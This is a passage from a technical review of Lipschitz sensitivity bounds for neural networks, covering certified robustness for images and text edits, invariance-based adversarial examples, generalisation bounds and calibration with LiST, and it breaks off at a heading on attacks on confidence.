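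Newhouse and colleagues take the small activations as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case, and suggest that the bound may be loose. That seems right, but the activations come from one batch of 393,000 tokens of ordinary text, and an attacker can search for unusual inputs. The true constant could be anywhere between the steepest slope anyone has found and 10²⁶⁴.

### Larger models in 2026

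Training methods that control spectral norms have since reached models with billions of parameters. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, keep the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix fixed throughout training. They trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters and another with 8 billion, of which about 1 billion are active at a time. Both learned better than they did with AdamW or Muon. In the smaller model, some activations were about a hundred times larger with AdamW than with the new method.

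Xie and colleagues apply these constraints to one matrix at a time to make training stable, and do not give a bound for the whole network. The best setting they found holds each norm at 2, on a scale that adjusts for the matrix's shape, so a simple product of the norms would double with every matrix.

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "impossible languages", versions of English with the words shuffled, reversed or marked in ways that no human language uses. When they fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on six such languages, an optimiser that clips singular values lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 4% to 7%.

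But Jia and colleagues report no numerical bound for the model either. Their theoretical bound multiplies the norms of the linear layers and the constants of the activation functions, which leaves out the multiplication of inputs inside attention. It also ignores the effect of adding a layer's input to its output, which can double the constant. The experiment is evidence that clipping helps training, but it doesn't show that clipping can certify the model's answers.

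Jia and colleagues' main finding is that larger models handle altered word order better. On a language that moves verb markers four words along, GPT-2's perplexity was 33% higher than on the control version, and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B's was 1.2% higher. Perplexity was measured after each model had been trained on the altered language, so the gap mostly reflects how well the model learned the new rule. A small gap doesn't show that the model's answers stay the same when someone rearranges a prompt.

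As of late 2026, no published language model with a billion or more parameters appears to have a small bound on the whole network. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

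### Which distance should the bound use?

Even with a tighter bound, we would still have to decide what counts as a small change to a text. For a photograph, Euclidean distance is a rough but reasonable guide, since pictures a tiny distance apart look the same to people. Text has no such natural scale, because we can't change a word by 1%, only replace it, remove it or add another.

Distances between embeddings can misrepresent differences in meaning. Words with opposite meanings, such as "increase" and "decrease", often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. The distance between two texts also depends on how the measure combines their tokens. Newhouse and colleagues take the largest difference at any position, so replacing one word can move a text as far as replacing every word. Furuya and colleagues treat a text as a distribution of tokens, so replacing one token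 in a thousand moves it by at most a thousandth of the distance between the two tokens' vectors.

Edit distance does not use embeddings. The most common version, Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from Hamming distance, which allows only replacements, and from semantic distance, which is meant to track meaning. A model that is stable under one of these distances may be unstable under another.

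### Certificates that count edits

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give the first Lipschitz certificates for edits to text. Their method, LipsLev, works on character-level classifiers with a convolutional layer, which slides a small window along the text.

Inserting one character shifts all the later ones, so comparing texts position by position would make almost everything look different. LipsLev instead uses a distance that allows a vector in either sequence to be skipped, adding that vector's length to the total. This distance can be set to equal Levenshtein distance on the raw characters, and it also works on the lists of real numbers inside the network. Each layer has a constant that limits how much it can increase the distance, and multiplying these constants limits how much one edit can change the gap between two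 labels' scores. If that limit is 1 and the gap is 2.7, two edits cannot change the label.

On AG-News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic, the most accurate model tested with LipsLev classified 74.80% of stories correctly. LipsLev certified that the model would stay correct after any one-character edit on 38.80% of stories, and after any two on 13.93%. Trying every possible one-character edit showed that the model actually stayed correct on 62.07%, but this took about 29 seconds per story, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

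As with Newhouse and colleagues' models, a small constant reduced accuracy. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, unconstrained classifiers reached 86% to 89% accuracy but had no certificates. Models with a constant of 1 reached only 63% to 67%, compared with 55.7% for always guessing the more common label. They had certificates for one edit on 7% to 11% of sentences.

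LipsLev doesn't cover transformers. Attention is one obstacle. Another is the tokeniser, which groups characters into tokens before the input reaches the network, so a single typo can change several tokens. Nobody has a suitable Lipschitz constant for tokenisation.

Randomized smoothing can get around both obstacles because it treats the classifier as a black box. *AdaptDel* (2025) describes a version for text that deletes tokens at random from many copies and takes a majority vote. If each token is deleted with probability 90%, an inserted token remains in only 10% of the copies, so it can change each label's share of the votes by at most 10 percentage points. Replacing a token is harder to certify because it removes an old token as well as adding a new one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses this kind of certificate and identifies replacements as the worst case.

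### One edit can reverse the right answer

Suppose a model that judges whether statements are true correctly accepts "A whale is a mammal". Inserting one word gives "A whale is not a mammal", which is false. "Whales belong to the class of animals that feed their young on milk" is also true, but it shares no words with the original, so turning one into the other takes 13 word edits (5 replacements and 8 insertions).

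A certificate that covers a single word edit would guarantee that the model also accepts the false sentence. To cover the paraphrase, the certificate would need a radius of 13 edits, which would include every other sentence of up to 13 words, true or false. Smoothing by deletion, for example, takes the model's majority vote over copies of the sentence with words deleted at random. At a deletion rate of 90%, nine copies in ten lose the word "not", so most of the votes cannot depend on it.

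Counting characters doesn't help, because a very small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Inserting "not" and a space takes four character edits, but changing one letter turns "The library is now open" into "The library is not open". Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to certify, with certified AG-News stories averaging 259 characters and the others 228. They suggest that one character usually matters less to the meaning of a longer text. That is plausible for typos, but changing "now" to "not" can reverse the key sentence of a text of any length.

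Word order causes similar trouble. Jia and colleagues use the sentence "The earth revolves around the sun". Swapping two of its six words gives "The sun revolves around the earth", which is false.

Edit certificates are therefore more useful for some tasks than others. A story about a football match is still about sport if someone adds "not" to it, so it is reasonable to want a topic classifier to be stable under small edits. Stability is less clearly desirable for classifying film reviews, where "not" can turn praise into criticism, and least clearly desirable for judging whether a statement is true.

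The natural remedy is to measure distance in meaning, which would put the paraphrase close and the negation far away, but no formula gives that distance. If another language model estimates it, the certificate depends on those estimates, which may be wrong for the sentences that matter.

Some researchers have settled for permitting only replacements from lists of synonyms. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Gregory Bonaert and others developed methods to verify transformers against such replacements. This restriction excludes changes involving "not", but it also excludes most paraphrases. Someone also has to decide which words are interchangeable, and this depends on the sentence. For example, "difficult" can replace "hard" in "a hard exam" but not in "a hard drive".

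## Does a certified answer have to be a correct one?

Even if a network had a tight sensitivity bound, in a distance measure suited to its task, its certificates would guarantee only that a label stays the same over some region, so a wrong label could be certified as easily as a right one.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose a classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 sorts photographs into cats and dogs and gets 95% of them right. If we swap its "cat" and "dog" scores, it gives every picture the opposite label and gets only 5% right.

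The swap doesn't change any certificate. If the old scores for two photographs differ by (p, q), the new ones differ by (q, p), and both differences have length √(p² + q²), so the Lipschitz constant is still 1. The gap between the higher and lower scores is also unchanged for every photograph, so every certified radius stays the same. A layer-by-layer calculation also gives the same bound as before, because the swap only exchanges two rows of the last weight matrix and two entries of its bias vector, which doesn't affect the matrix's singular values.

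Swapping the two labels of a binary classifier leaves its sensitivity unchanged but turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a, so low sensitivity alone can't guarantee an accuracy above one half. With more classes, the guarantee is even weaker. If we shift the ten labels of CIFAR-10 by one place, so that each class takes the name of the next, every picture a network used to get right becomes wrong, and only those it used to get wrong can become right. LipNeXt's accuracy would fall from 92.7% to at most 7.3%, but its certified radii would stay the same.

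Even the weaker guarantee fails for a constant classifier. A program that answers "cat" to everything has L = 0, the lowest possible value, and its label never changes, however much the input does. Its accuracy is the share of inputs that are cats, which could be anything from zero to 100%. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a program that always answers "healthy" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every case.

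Brau and colleagues also say that certification, as they define it, establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model is wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it "remains confidently wrong throughout a neighborhood". They add that to certify correctness, the model would need access to the right answer at the time of use, and that no current method comes close to this.

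Certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers, and we know which answers are correct because people have already labelled every picture in the test set. The sensitivity bound supplies only the radius. Without those labels, we could still calculate what share of the pictures have a certified radius of at least 36/255, but not how many of them the network gets right. Someone who submits a new photograph likewise receives the network's answer and a radius, but no correct label to check the answer against.

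### How a bound can force a mistake

A sensitivity bound can't make a classifier right, but it can make one wrong. Suppose two photographs lie a distance d apart, and one shows a cat and the other a dog. To be right on both with margin m, the network's cat score must exceed its dog score by at least m on the first picture and fall short of it by at least m on the second. The difference between the two scores must therefore change by at least 2m. As the derivation of the certified radius showed, it can change by at most √2·L·d, so

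L ≥ √2 · m / d.

For m = 1 and d = 0.1, L must be at least 14.1. A network with L = 1 that gets both pictures right must have a margin of about 0.07 or less on at least one of them.

A margin of m gives a certified radius of m/(√2·L), which the inequality limits to d/2. In other words, two certified regions with different labels cannot overlap, because the network gives each picture only one label. If a network correctly labels a picture of a cat with a certified radius of 0.2, and a picture of a dog lies at distance 0.1, the certificate proves that the network calls the dog a cat.

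*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) concludes that the training data limit how small a classifier's Lipschitz constant can be. If two training points of different classes are very close, any classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near them.

A small Lipschitz constant L does not by itself force errors. Dividing all of a network's scores by L lowers the constant to 1 and shrinks the margins, but leaves every label unchanged. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) argues that a misunderstanding of this point gave networks with L = 1 an undeserved reputation for poor accuracy. The usual training loss approaches zero only as margins grow without limit, which they can't do in a network with L = 1. The low accuracy is partly due to a scale factor in the loss that most people leave at its default value. With a suitable setting of the loss,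 a small network with L = 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### When the picture changes and the label does not

The bound forces a mistake only if the certified region contains an input with a different right answer. To find such inputs, researchers change what a picture shows while keeping the network's label the same. They call the result an invariance-based adversarial example, in contrast to the usual kind, which changes the label but not what the picture shows.

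Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that discards no information, so that they could run it backwards from its last layer to the exact input. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the numbers in that layer served as scores for the 1,000 classes, and the rest did not affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first.

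This classifier performed about as well as ResNet-18, a standard network, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 30.4%. A search on another standard network, ResNet-152, also produced pictures with different content and nearly identical scores. Because the scores barely move, changes in content like these are compatible with any Lipschitz bound, however small.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to training, which does not push a network to learn more features once the ones it has predict the label. They added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, in a position that identified the class. A standard network made no errors on the training digits but got 73.8% of test digits wrong when they lacked the extra pixel, a difference a person would barely notice. The researchers then trained their reversible network with an added penalty for any class information left in the unused numbers.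 This reduced its error on the same test from 57.1% to 34.7%.

The changes in the ImageNet experiment could be of any size, so they may fall outside the certified radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for changes inside it. They used MNIST, whose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3 or 0.4. For each test digit, their program slightly shifted and rotated training images of other digits to find the closest match, then changed the test digit to resemble that match as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

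Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. At the limit of 0.4, the program's alterations succeeded on 37% of its 100 digits, and the hand-made ones on 88%.

The researchers showed these pictures to a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at the same limit. On the 100 automatic examples, it gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the certificate required, but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof behind the certificate was sound, but the assumption that the right label also stays the same everywhere within the limit was wrong.

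Networks trained for stability were more vulnerable to such examples than ordinary ones. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported this, and Tramèr and colleagues measured the difference. On the automatically generated examples that had changed people's judgments at the limit of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the people 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 never agreed with them.

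A limit of 0.4 is large enough to let every black pixel move two-fifths of the way to white. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet certificates described earlier cover changes that, if spread evenly, come to around one or two brightness levels per colour value, which will rarely alter what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because no one had achieved robustness to sizeable changes on any other image task. They expect the same problem on other tasks as certified radii grow.

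A smaller radius does not fully solve the problem, because two changes of the same size can differ in whether they alter what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch perfectly recognisable. A network whose label stays the same under every change of that size would therefore give the pineapple picture the same label as the goldfinch.

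A better distance would put every picture of a goldfinch closer to other pictures of goldfinches than to anything else, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a distance, we would need only one labelled example of each class, because we could give any new picture the label of the nearest example and always be right. The same reasoning applies to a distance between sentences that puts paraphrases close together and negations far apart.

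### Are real classes far enough apart?

Some researchers had concluded from results like these, and from the lower accuracy of robust networks, that robustness and accuracy inevitably conflict. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that the two conflict only if pictures of different classes lie close together, so they measured how close such pictures are. For each picture they found the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any single colour value. The table gives the smallest such distance within each training set, next to the size of change that researchers usually test. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

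| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Usual test size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 |

To reach the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues removed three examples, including a picture that appeared twice with different labels. No classifier can match both labels, whatever its Lipschitz constant. They also removed a few duplicates and noisy pictures from Restricted ImageNet, which covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

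They then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are separated. Suppose members of different classes are always at least 2r apart. For each class, define a score as the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score. For a cat, the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the cat score stays below 1 and the others stay above it. The classifier therefore labels every class member correctly, and the label stays the same when the input moves from that member by less than r.

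A sensitivity bound needn't reduce accuracy on well-separated data. But the proof assumes that we can measure the distance to every possible cat, including ones nobody has labelled. The classifier is accurate because it uses those distances, and the bound adds only stability.

Training may not find such a classifier, even if one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a learning algorithm can find a perfectly accurate one, and argues that these two facts don't make a robust and accurate classifier learnable. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, where the robust networks they tested did much better on their training pictures than on new ones.

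The measurements also cover only pictures in the data sets. On MNIST, half of the smallest distance is 0.37, so there is a classifier that labels every training digit correctly and is stable to changes of that size. Yet Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by only 0.3 and changed how people read them. Both results can hold because the altered digits are not in MNIST. A classifier can therefore have perfect certified robust accuracy on a data set and still be certified to give wrong answers about slightly altered pictures outside it.

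Later work found the same problem on CIFAR-10, at the size of change researchers normally use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of test pictures under attack, a record at the time, when each colour value could change by up to 8/255 (about 0.031). The attack produced 2,629 pictures that fooled the network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to classify them. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognisable, but 39% of the 727 seemed to show a different class clearly enough to fool most of the people too.

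If the people had classified all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy would have been about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will stop rising near this level, however large the networks. Three people from one team are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool an unusually robust network, so the exact share may not carry over to other networks. But even when pictures are changed by about a seventh of the distance between CIFAR-10's classes, the assumption that the right label stays the same is only approximately true. A network that kept its label on all those pictures would be more stable than people are, but it would misclassify some of them.

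Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, go further and question whether the original labels are always certain. They show a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. Even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong about pictures like this. Requiring one label to hold throughout a region spreads the uncertainty to every picture within reach of an ambiguous one. From estimates of how the CIFAR-10 classes overlap, they calculate that certified robust accuracy can't exceed 67.49% for the changes they studied. Published results had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The calculation applies to changes limited separately for each colour value, so it doesn't contradict LipNeXt's higher figures for small Euclidean radii.

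This ceiling is hard to reconcile with the wide gaps Yang and colleagues measured. The two results rest on different assumptions about pictures nobody has collected. Yang and colleagues' data contain almost no ambiguous examples, and Zhang and Sun have to estimate how common such examples are. The ceiling is therefore weaker evidence than people's judgements of actual pictures, though it supports the same conclusion.

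Training can at least reduce the conflict. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained a small MNIST network in several ways (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023). They tested it on ordinary digits, on digits with small adversarial changes that keep their meaning, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand to change their meaning.

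| Training | Ordinary digits | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| With meaning-preserving changes | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The combined training made the network somewhat less stable but more responsive to changes that matter. Ten people labelled 500 altered digits for this training, because the program that altered the digits did not label them reliably. When Rauter and colleagues instead retrained the standard network on 500 altered digits with the program's labels, its accuracy on ordinary digits fell to 7.9%.

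### Carrying a checked answer to nearby inputs

A sensitivity bound becomes much more useful once someone has checked an answer. Suppose the network f and the truth g both give numbers, such as a predicted and an actual temperature. Let f have Lipschitz constant L and g have constant M, in the same distance. If we have checked the network's error at a point a, then its error at any other point x satisfies

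|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(a) − g(a)| + (L + M) · ‖x − a‖.

The error at x, which is the difference between f(x) and g(x), is at most the sum of three amounts. The network's output changes by at most L·‖x − a‖ between x and a, the network's error at a is the one we checked, and the truth changes by at most M·‖x − a‖ between a and x. If the checked error is 0.01, L = 2, M = 1 and x is 0.05 away from a, the error at x is at most 0.01 + (2 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.16.

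Two of these quantities can't be derived from the network's weights. The truth at a has to be measured, and M, which bounds how fast the truth can change, has to come from knowledge of the world.

Similarly, if a classifier's label is right at a, it is right at every input within the certified radius, as long as the right answer doesn't change within that radius. When one word such as "not" can reverse the right answer, checking one sentence can't establish whether the label is right for its nearest neighbours. We can infer a good deal from one check when the right answer is a physical quantity that varies smoothly.

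In *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024) used the inequality to check networks that predict how a physical system will move. They divided the possible states of each system into a grid, found measured data points in or near each cell, and calculated the largest error that the inequality allowed anywhere in the cell. The largest of these values bounds the error over the whole grid. Their theorem also allows for measurement error, though they treated the measurements as exact in their experiments.

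For a simulated linear system, an ordinary network had an average sensitivity bound of 18.9 and a guaranteed maximum error of 2.36. A network built to have low sensitivity had a bound of 2.01 and a guaranteed maximum error of 0.51. Their mean squared errors on test data were almost equal, at 0.00541 and 0.00540. Lower sensitivity therefore allowed a much tighter error guarantee but hardly changed accuracy. Even the tighter guarantee was cautious, since the typical test error was only about 0.07 (the square root of 0.0054).

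The difference grows much larger when a network predicts many steps ahead, because each error affects the next prediction. Wei and colleagues prove that if the error in predicted speed is at most e, then after time t the predicted position is off by at most (e/L)·(exp(L·t) − 1). With the figures above, this bound after one unit of time is about 1.6 for the low-sensitivity network and about 20 million for the ordinary one.

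Adding L and M can give a looser bound than necessary, because the network and the truth often change together. If a network's prediction is always exactly 0.1 too high, then f − g never changes, and checking one point gives the error everywhere. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, estimate the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g directly. In their one-dimensional example, this constant is 0.192, the largest error at a training point is 0.116, and every point is within 0.363 of a training point. The error is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 ≈ 0.186 throughout the interval.

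But nobody can prove a bound on f − g without knowing g, so Knuth and colleagues estimate one. They sample many pairs of points, record the steepest change in the error, and use extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest change possible. Their guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, and strictly only in the limit of infinitely many samples. It also requires the truth to be deterministic, since two different measurements of the same state would imply an infinite slope. Under these assumptions, the method can keep a robot inside a "trusted" region near the training data. They tested it in planning for a quadrotor drone and a robot arm, where a planner that used the same learned model but ignored the error bound could become unsafe.

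### How many points would we have to check?

To cover every input this way, we need a checked point near each one. Suppose an input consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any one of them. Let L = M = 1, and suppose the network is exactly right at every checked point. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 everywhere, every input must be within 0.1/(1 + 1) = 0.05 of a checked point. Each checked point then covers an interval of length 0.1 in every dimension, so we need ten points per dimension, or 10ⁿ in total.

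With one dimension, ten checks are enough. With ten dimensions, we need ten billion, which would take a little under three hours at a million checks per second. With 100 dimensions, we need 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions. If we use Euclidean distance, we need even more checks, because a ball of radius 0.05 fills much less space than a cube of side 0.1. In ten dimensions, we would need at least four trillion.

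Making the network less sensitive reduces the number of points we need to check, but only up to a point. Even if L could be zero, the truth could still change at rate M, so we would need five points along each dimension, or about ten million points in ten dimensions and 8 × 10⁶⁹ in 100. No method that relies only on the checked answers and M could use fewer, because the truth could rise or fall between the checked points without affecting any check.

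The main reason to be less pessimistic is that real inputs don't fill the whole input space. Most combinations of 3,072 colour values look like static, so nobody needs to classify them. If the relevant inputs vary in only a few ways, as the positions of a robot arm do, the number of checks needed depends mainly on how many ways they vary. The guarantee then covers only the region around the checked points, so someone has to detect inputs that fall outside it.

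### What a bound adds to a set of labelled examples

We need far fewer checks if we ask for a low error rate on typical inputs instead of a small error on every one. Statisticians call a result of this kind a generalisation bound, because it limits how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove one that depends on the product of the layers' spectral norms. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small term for sampling luck, it has the form

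error rate on new examples ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + B·R / (γ·√n).

n is the number of training examples, B is their typical length as vectors, and γ is any positive margin we choose. R is the product of the spectral norms (and activation constants), multiplied by a correction that depends on the size and shape of the weight matrices. If R is small, the network can't have fitted its training examples by changing its output sharply between them, so its success on those examples is better evidence about new ones. The number of input dimensions barely appears in the formula, whereas it was the exponent in the number of grid points.

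The formula's accuracy guarantee depends on the labels, through the first term, as well as on low sensitivity. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the network is wrong. If we swap the outputs of an accurate cat-and-dog classifier, it becomes wrong on most examples. R stays the same, but the share of training examples with a low margin rises from near zero to near one, so the formula no longer guarantees anything about accuracy.

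A large margin is also not enough without R. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a formula using only the margin would be invalid, because scaling up the weights would increase every margin without changing any answer. R grows along with the margins and cancels the effect.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by training the same network design twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network fit both sets, although random labels give it nothing to learn about new pictures. The raw margins looked similar, but fitting random labels required larger spectral norms, and the margins divided by R were clearly smaller for the random labels. This agrees with the inequality for forced mistakes, since random labelling gives many similar pictures different labels. Among networks that fit their training labels equally well, the Lipschitz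 constant can therefore be evidence about accuracy on new examples.

The formula is weak evidence for any single network, because R has all the looseness of the product bound. If R is a million and both B and γ are about 1, we need around a trillion labelled examples to bring the second term down to 1. Even then, the formula only shows that the error rate is at most 100%, which guarantees nothing. Bartlett and colleagues therefore use the formula to compare networks and data sets, not to calculate an error rate. It also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training set, so it doesn't cover pictures that someone has altered on purpose.

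## Does bounded sensitivity make a model's confidence trustworthy?

Most classifiers report a confidence along with each label. Users can cope with some wrong labels if the confidence shows how often to expect them. A classifier usually calculates its confidence by applying the softmax function to its scores. With two labels, the confidence is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the difference between the two scores, so a margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

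A sensitivity bound limits how fast the scores, and therefore the confidence, can change. It doesn't guarantee calibration, which depends on whether the confidence matches how often the model is right.

### One radius, many confidences

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct the confidence of a trained classifier. It divides all the scores by a positive number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the highest score stays the highest, so the predicted label never changes.

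Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 gives a picture the scores 2 and 0. The margin is 2, so the certified radius is 2/(√2 · 1), or 1.41, and the confidence is 88%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 4 changes them to 0.5 and 0 and reduces the Lipschitz constant to 0.25. The certified radius is still 1.41, from 0.5/(√2 · 0.25), but the confidence falls to 62%.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) points out that changing the temperature T doesn't change the certified radius of any input, because T cancels out of the formula. By varying T, we can give this picture any confidence between 50% and 100% without changing its certificate. A list of certified radii therefore can't show whether a network is calibrated.

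To choose T, we need labelled examples that the network was not trained on. Suppose the network gives each of 100 such pictures the scores 2 and 0. If it is right on 75 of them, the confidence should be 75%, which requires T = 1.82. If it is right on 95, T should be 0.68. The certificates are the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to choose T.

Some classifiers can't be calibrated at any temperature. The cat-and-dog classifier with swapped scores keeps every certificate but is right only 5% of the time. If it always reports 95% confidence, raising the temperature can only lower that towards 50%, which is still 45 percentage points too high.

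### Adjusting L until the confidence fits

A small L doesn't guarantee calibration, and it can make a network underconfident. Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are a distance of 1 apart. The inequality for forced mistakes implies that a network with L = 1 that gets both right must have a margin of 0.71 or less on at least one of them, so its confidence on that picture is at most 67%. If the network is nearly always right about such pictures, it is underconfident. With L = 32, the margin could be as large as 22.6 on both, and the confidence nearly 100%.

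Chiron and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with values of L from 1 to 128. The networks were underconfident at low values and overconfident at high ones, and calibration error was lowest at an L of about 32. The researchers also multiplied the scores of the network trained with L = 1 by various factors. Its calibration was best at a factor of about 1.85, which gives a network with a constant of about 1.85.

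The two values differ so much because the network trained with L = 1 was right only 63% of the time, compared with 87% for the one trained with L = 32. A less accurate network should be less confident, so it needs smaller margins. No single Lipschitz constant makes every network calibrated, since the right value depends on the network's accuracy.

Their training method, Lipschitz Scaling Training (LiST), searches for this value automatically. It sets aside 10% of the training pictures. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature T that best fits the network's confidence to the correct labels of the held-out pictures, then replaces L with L/T. If T is above 1, the network is overconfident and L falls. For example, a T of 1.25 lowers L from 40 to 32. If T is below 1, the network is underconfident and L rises. The method spreads L evenly over 18 layers, so an L of 34.66 lets each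 layer stretch a difference by a factor of up to about 1.22.

At first the network has learned little and is underconfident, so L rises quickly. As the network learns, it becomes overconfident and L falls again. Chiron and colleagues started the search at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and the final values of L were within 3% of each other. L took about 2,200 passes through the data to stabilise. The method then fixes L and trains for another 100 passes on all the pictures, including those it had set aside.

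The table compares LiST with some of the networks trained at a fixed L. The last column gives certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255. "Offset" means a change to the training loss that rewards larger margins.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% (underconfident) | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% (underconfident) | 62.1% |
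| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% (underconfident) | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% (overconfident) | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% (overconfident) | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 34.5% |
| LiST with offset | 76.9% | 1.2% | 63.1% |

The most robust fixed-L network in the table (L = 4) had a calibration error of 13.5%. The two LiST networks were both well calibrated, but one had nearly twice the certified robust accuracy of the other. Well-calibrated networks can therefore differ considerably in certified robustness.

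The paper's results for LiST without the offset are not entirely consistent. A separate table gives a calibration error of 1.27% and a certified robust accuracy of 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting. The calibration error is still lower than at L = 32, but the certified robust accuracy is lower too.

On harder data sets, LiST settled at lower values of L. On CIFAR-100, L was 24.96, with 57.3% accuracy, a calibration error of 1.6% and certified robust accuracy of 10.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, L was 14.72, with 42.8% accuracy, a calibration error of 2.1% and certified robust accuracy of 12.9%. L also depends on the amount of training data, and it settled at 5.20 with only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

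An ordinary network without a Lipschitz constraint had 93.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 4.7%. But Chiron and colleagues used labelled pictures to adjust only LiST's confidence. They did not apply temperature scaling to the other networks, because they wanted to measure calibration straight after training. The comparison therefore doesn't show that LiST is better calibrated than an ordinary network with a well-chosen temperature. LiST's clearer advantage is that its network also has certificates.

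### What the existence proof assumes

Chiron and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a suitable L exists. T(L) is the best temperature for a network trained with a given L. If T(L) is below 1 for some small L, above 1 for some larger L, and continuous in between, it must equal 1 for some L between the two.

The proof assumes all three of these conditions. Underconfidence at small L and overconfidence at large L are plausible, and the experiments agree with both. The absence of jumps is harder to justify, because training with a slightly different L could produce a quite different network. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the consistent results from different starting points as evidence that it rarely matters. The proof also requires the network to make at least one mistake on the labelled pictures and, on average across those pictures, to give the correct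 label a higher score than the average label. A cat-and-dog classifier with swapped labels fails the last condition.

A network can be miscalibrated even if its best temperature is 1, which means only that no single rescaling would improve the fit. Suppose a two-label classifier reports 90% confidence on half its inputs and is right on 80% of them, and reports 70% confidence on the other half and is right on 96% of them. Raising T would improve the fit on the first half, where the classifier is overconfident, and worsen it on the second, where it is underconfident. These effects cancel, so the best temperature is almost exactly 1, even though the calibration error is 18 percentage points.

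Chiron and colleagues call calibration an "unsupervised criterion" for choosing L. Nobody has to tune L by hand, but the search needs the correct labels of the held-out pictures to calculate T.

### Attacks on confidence

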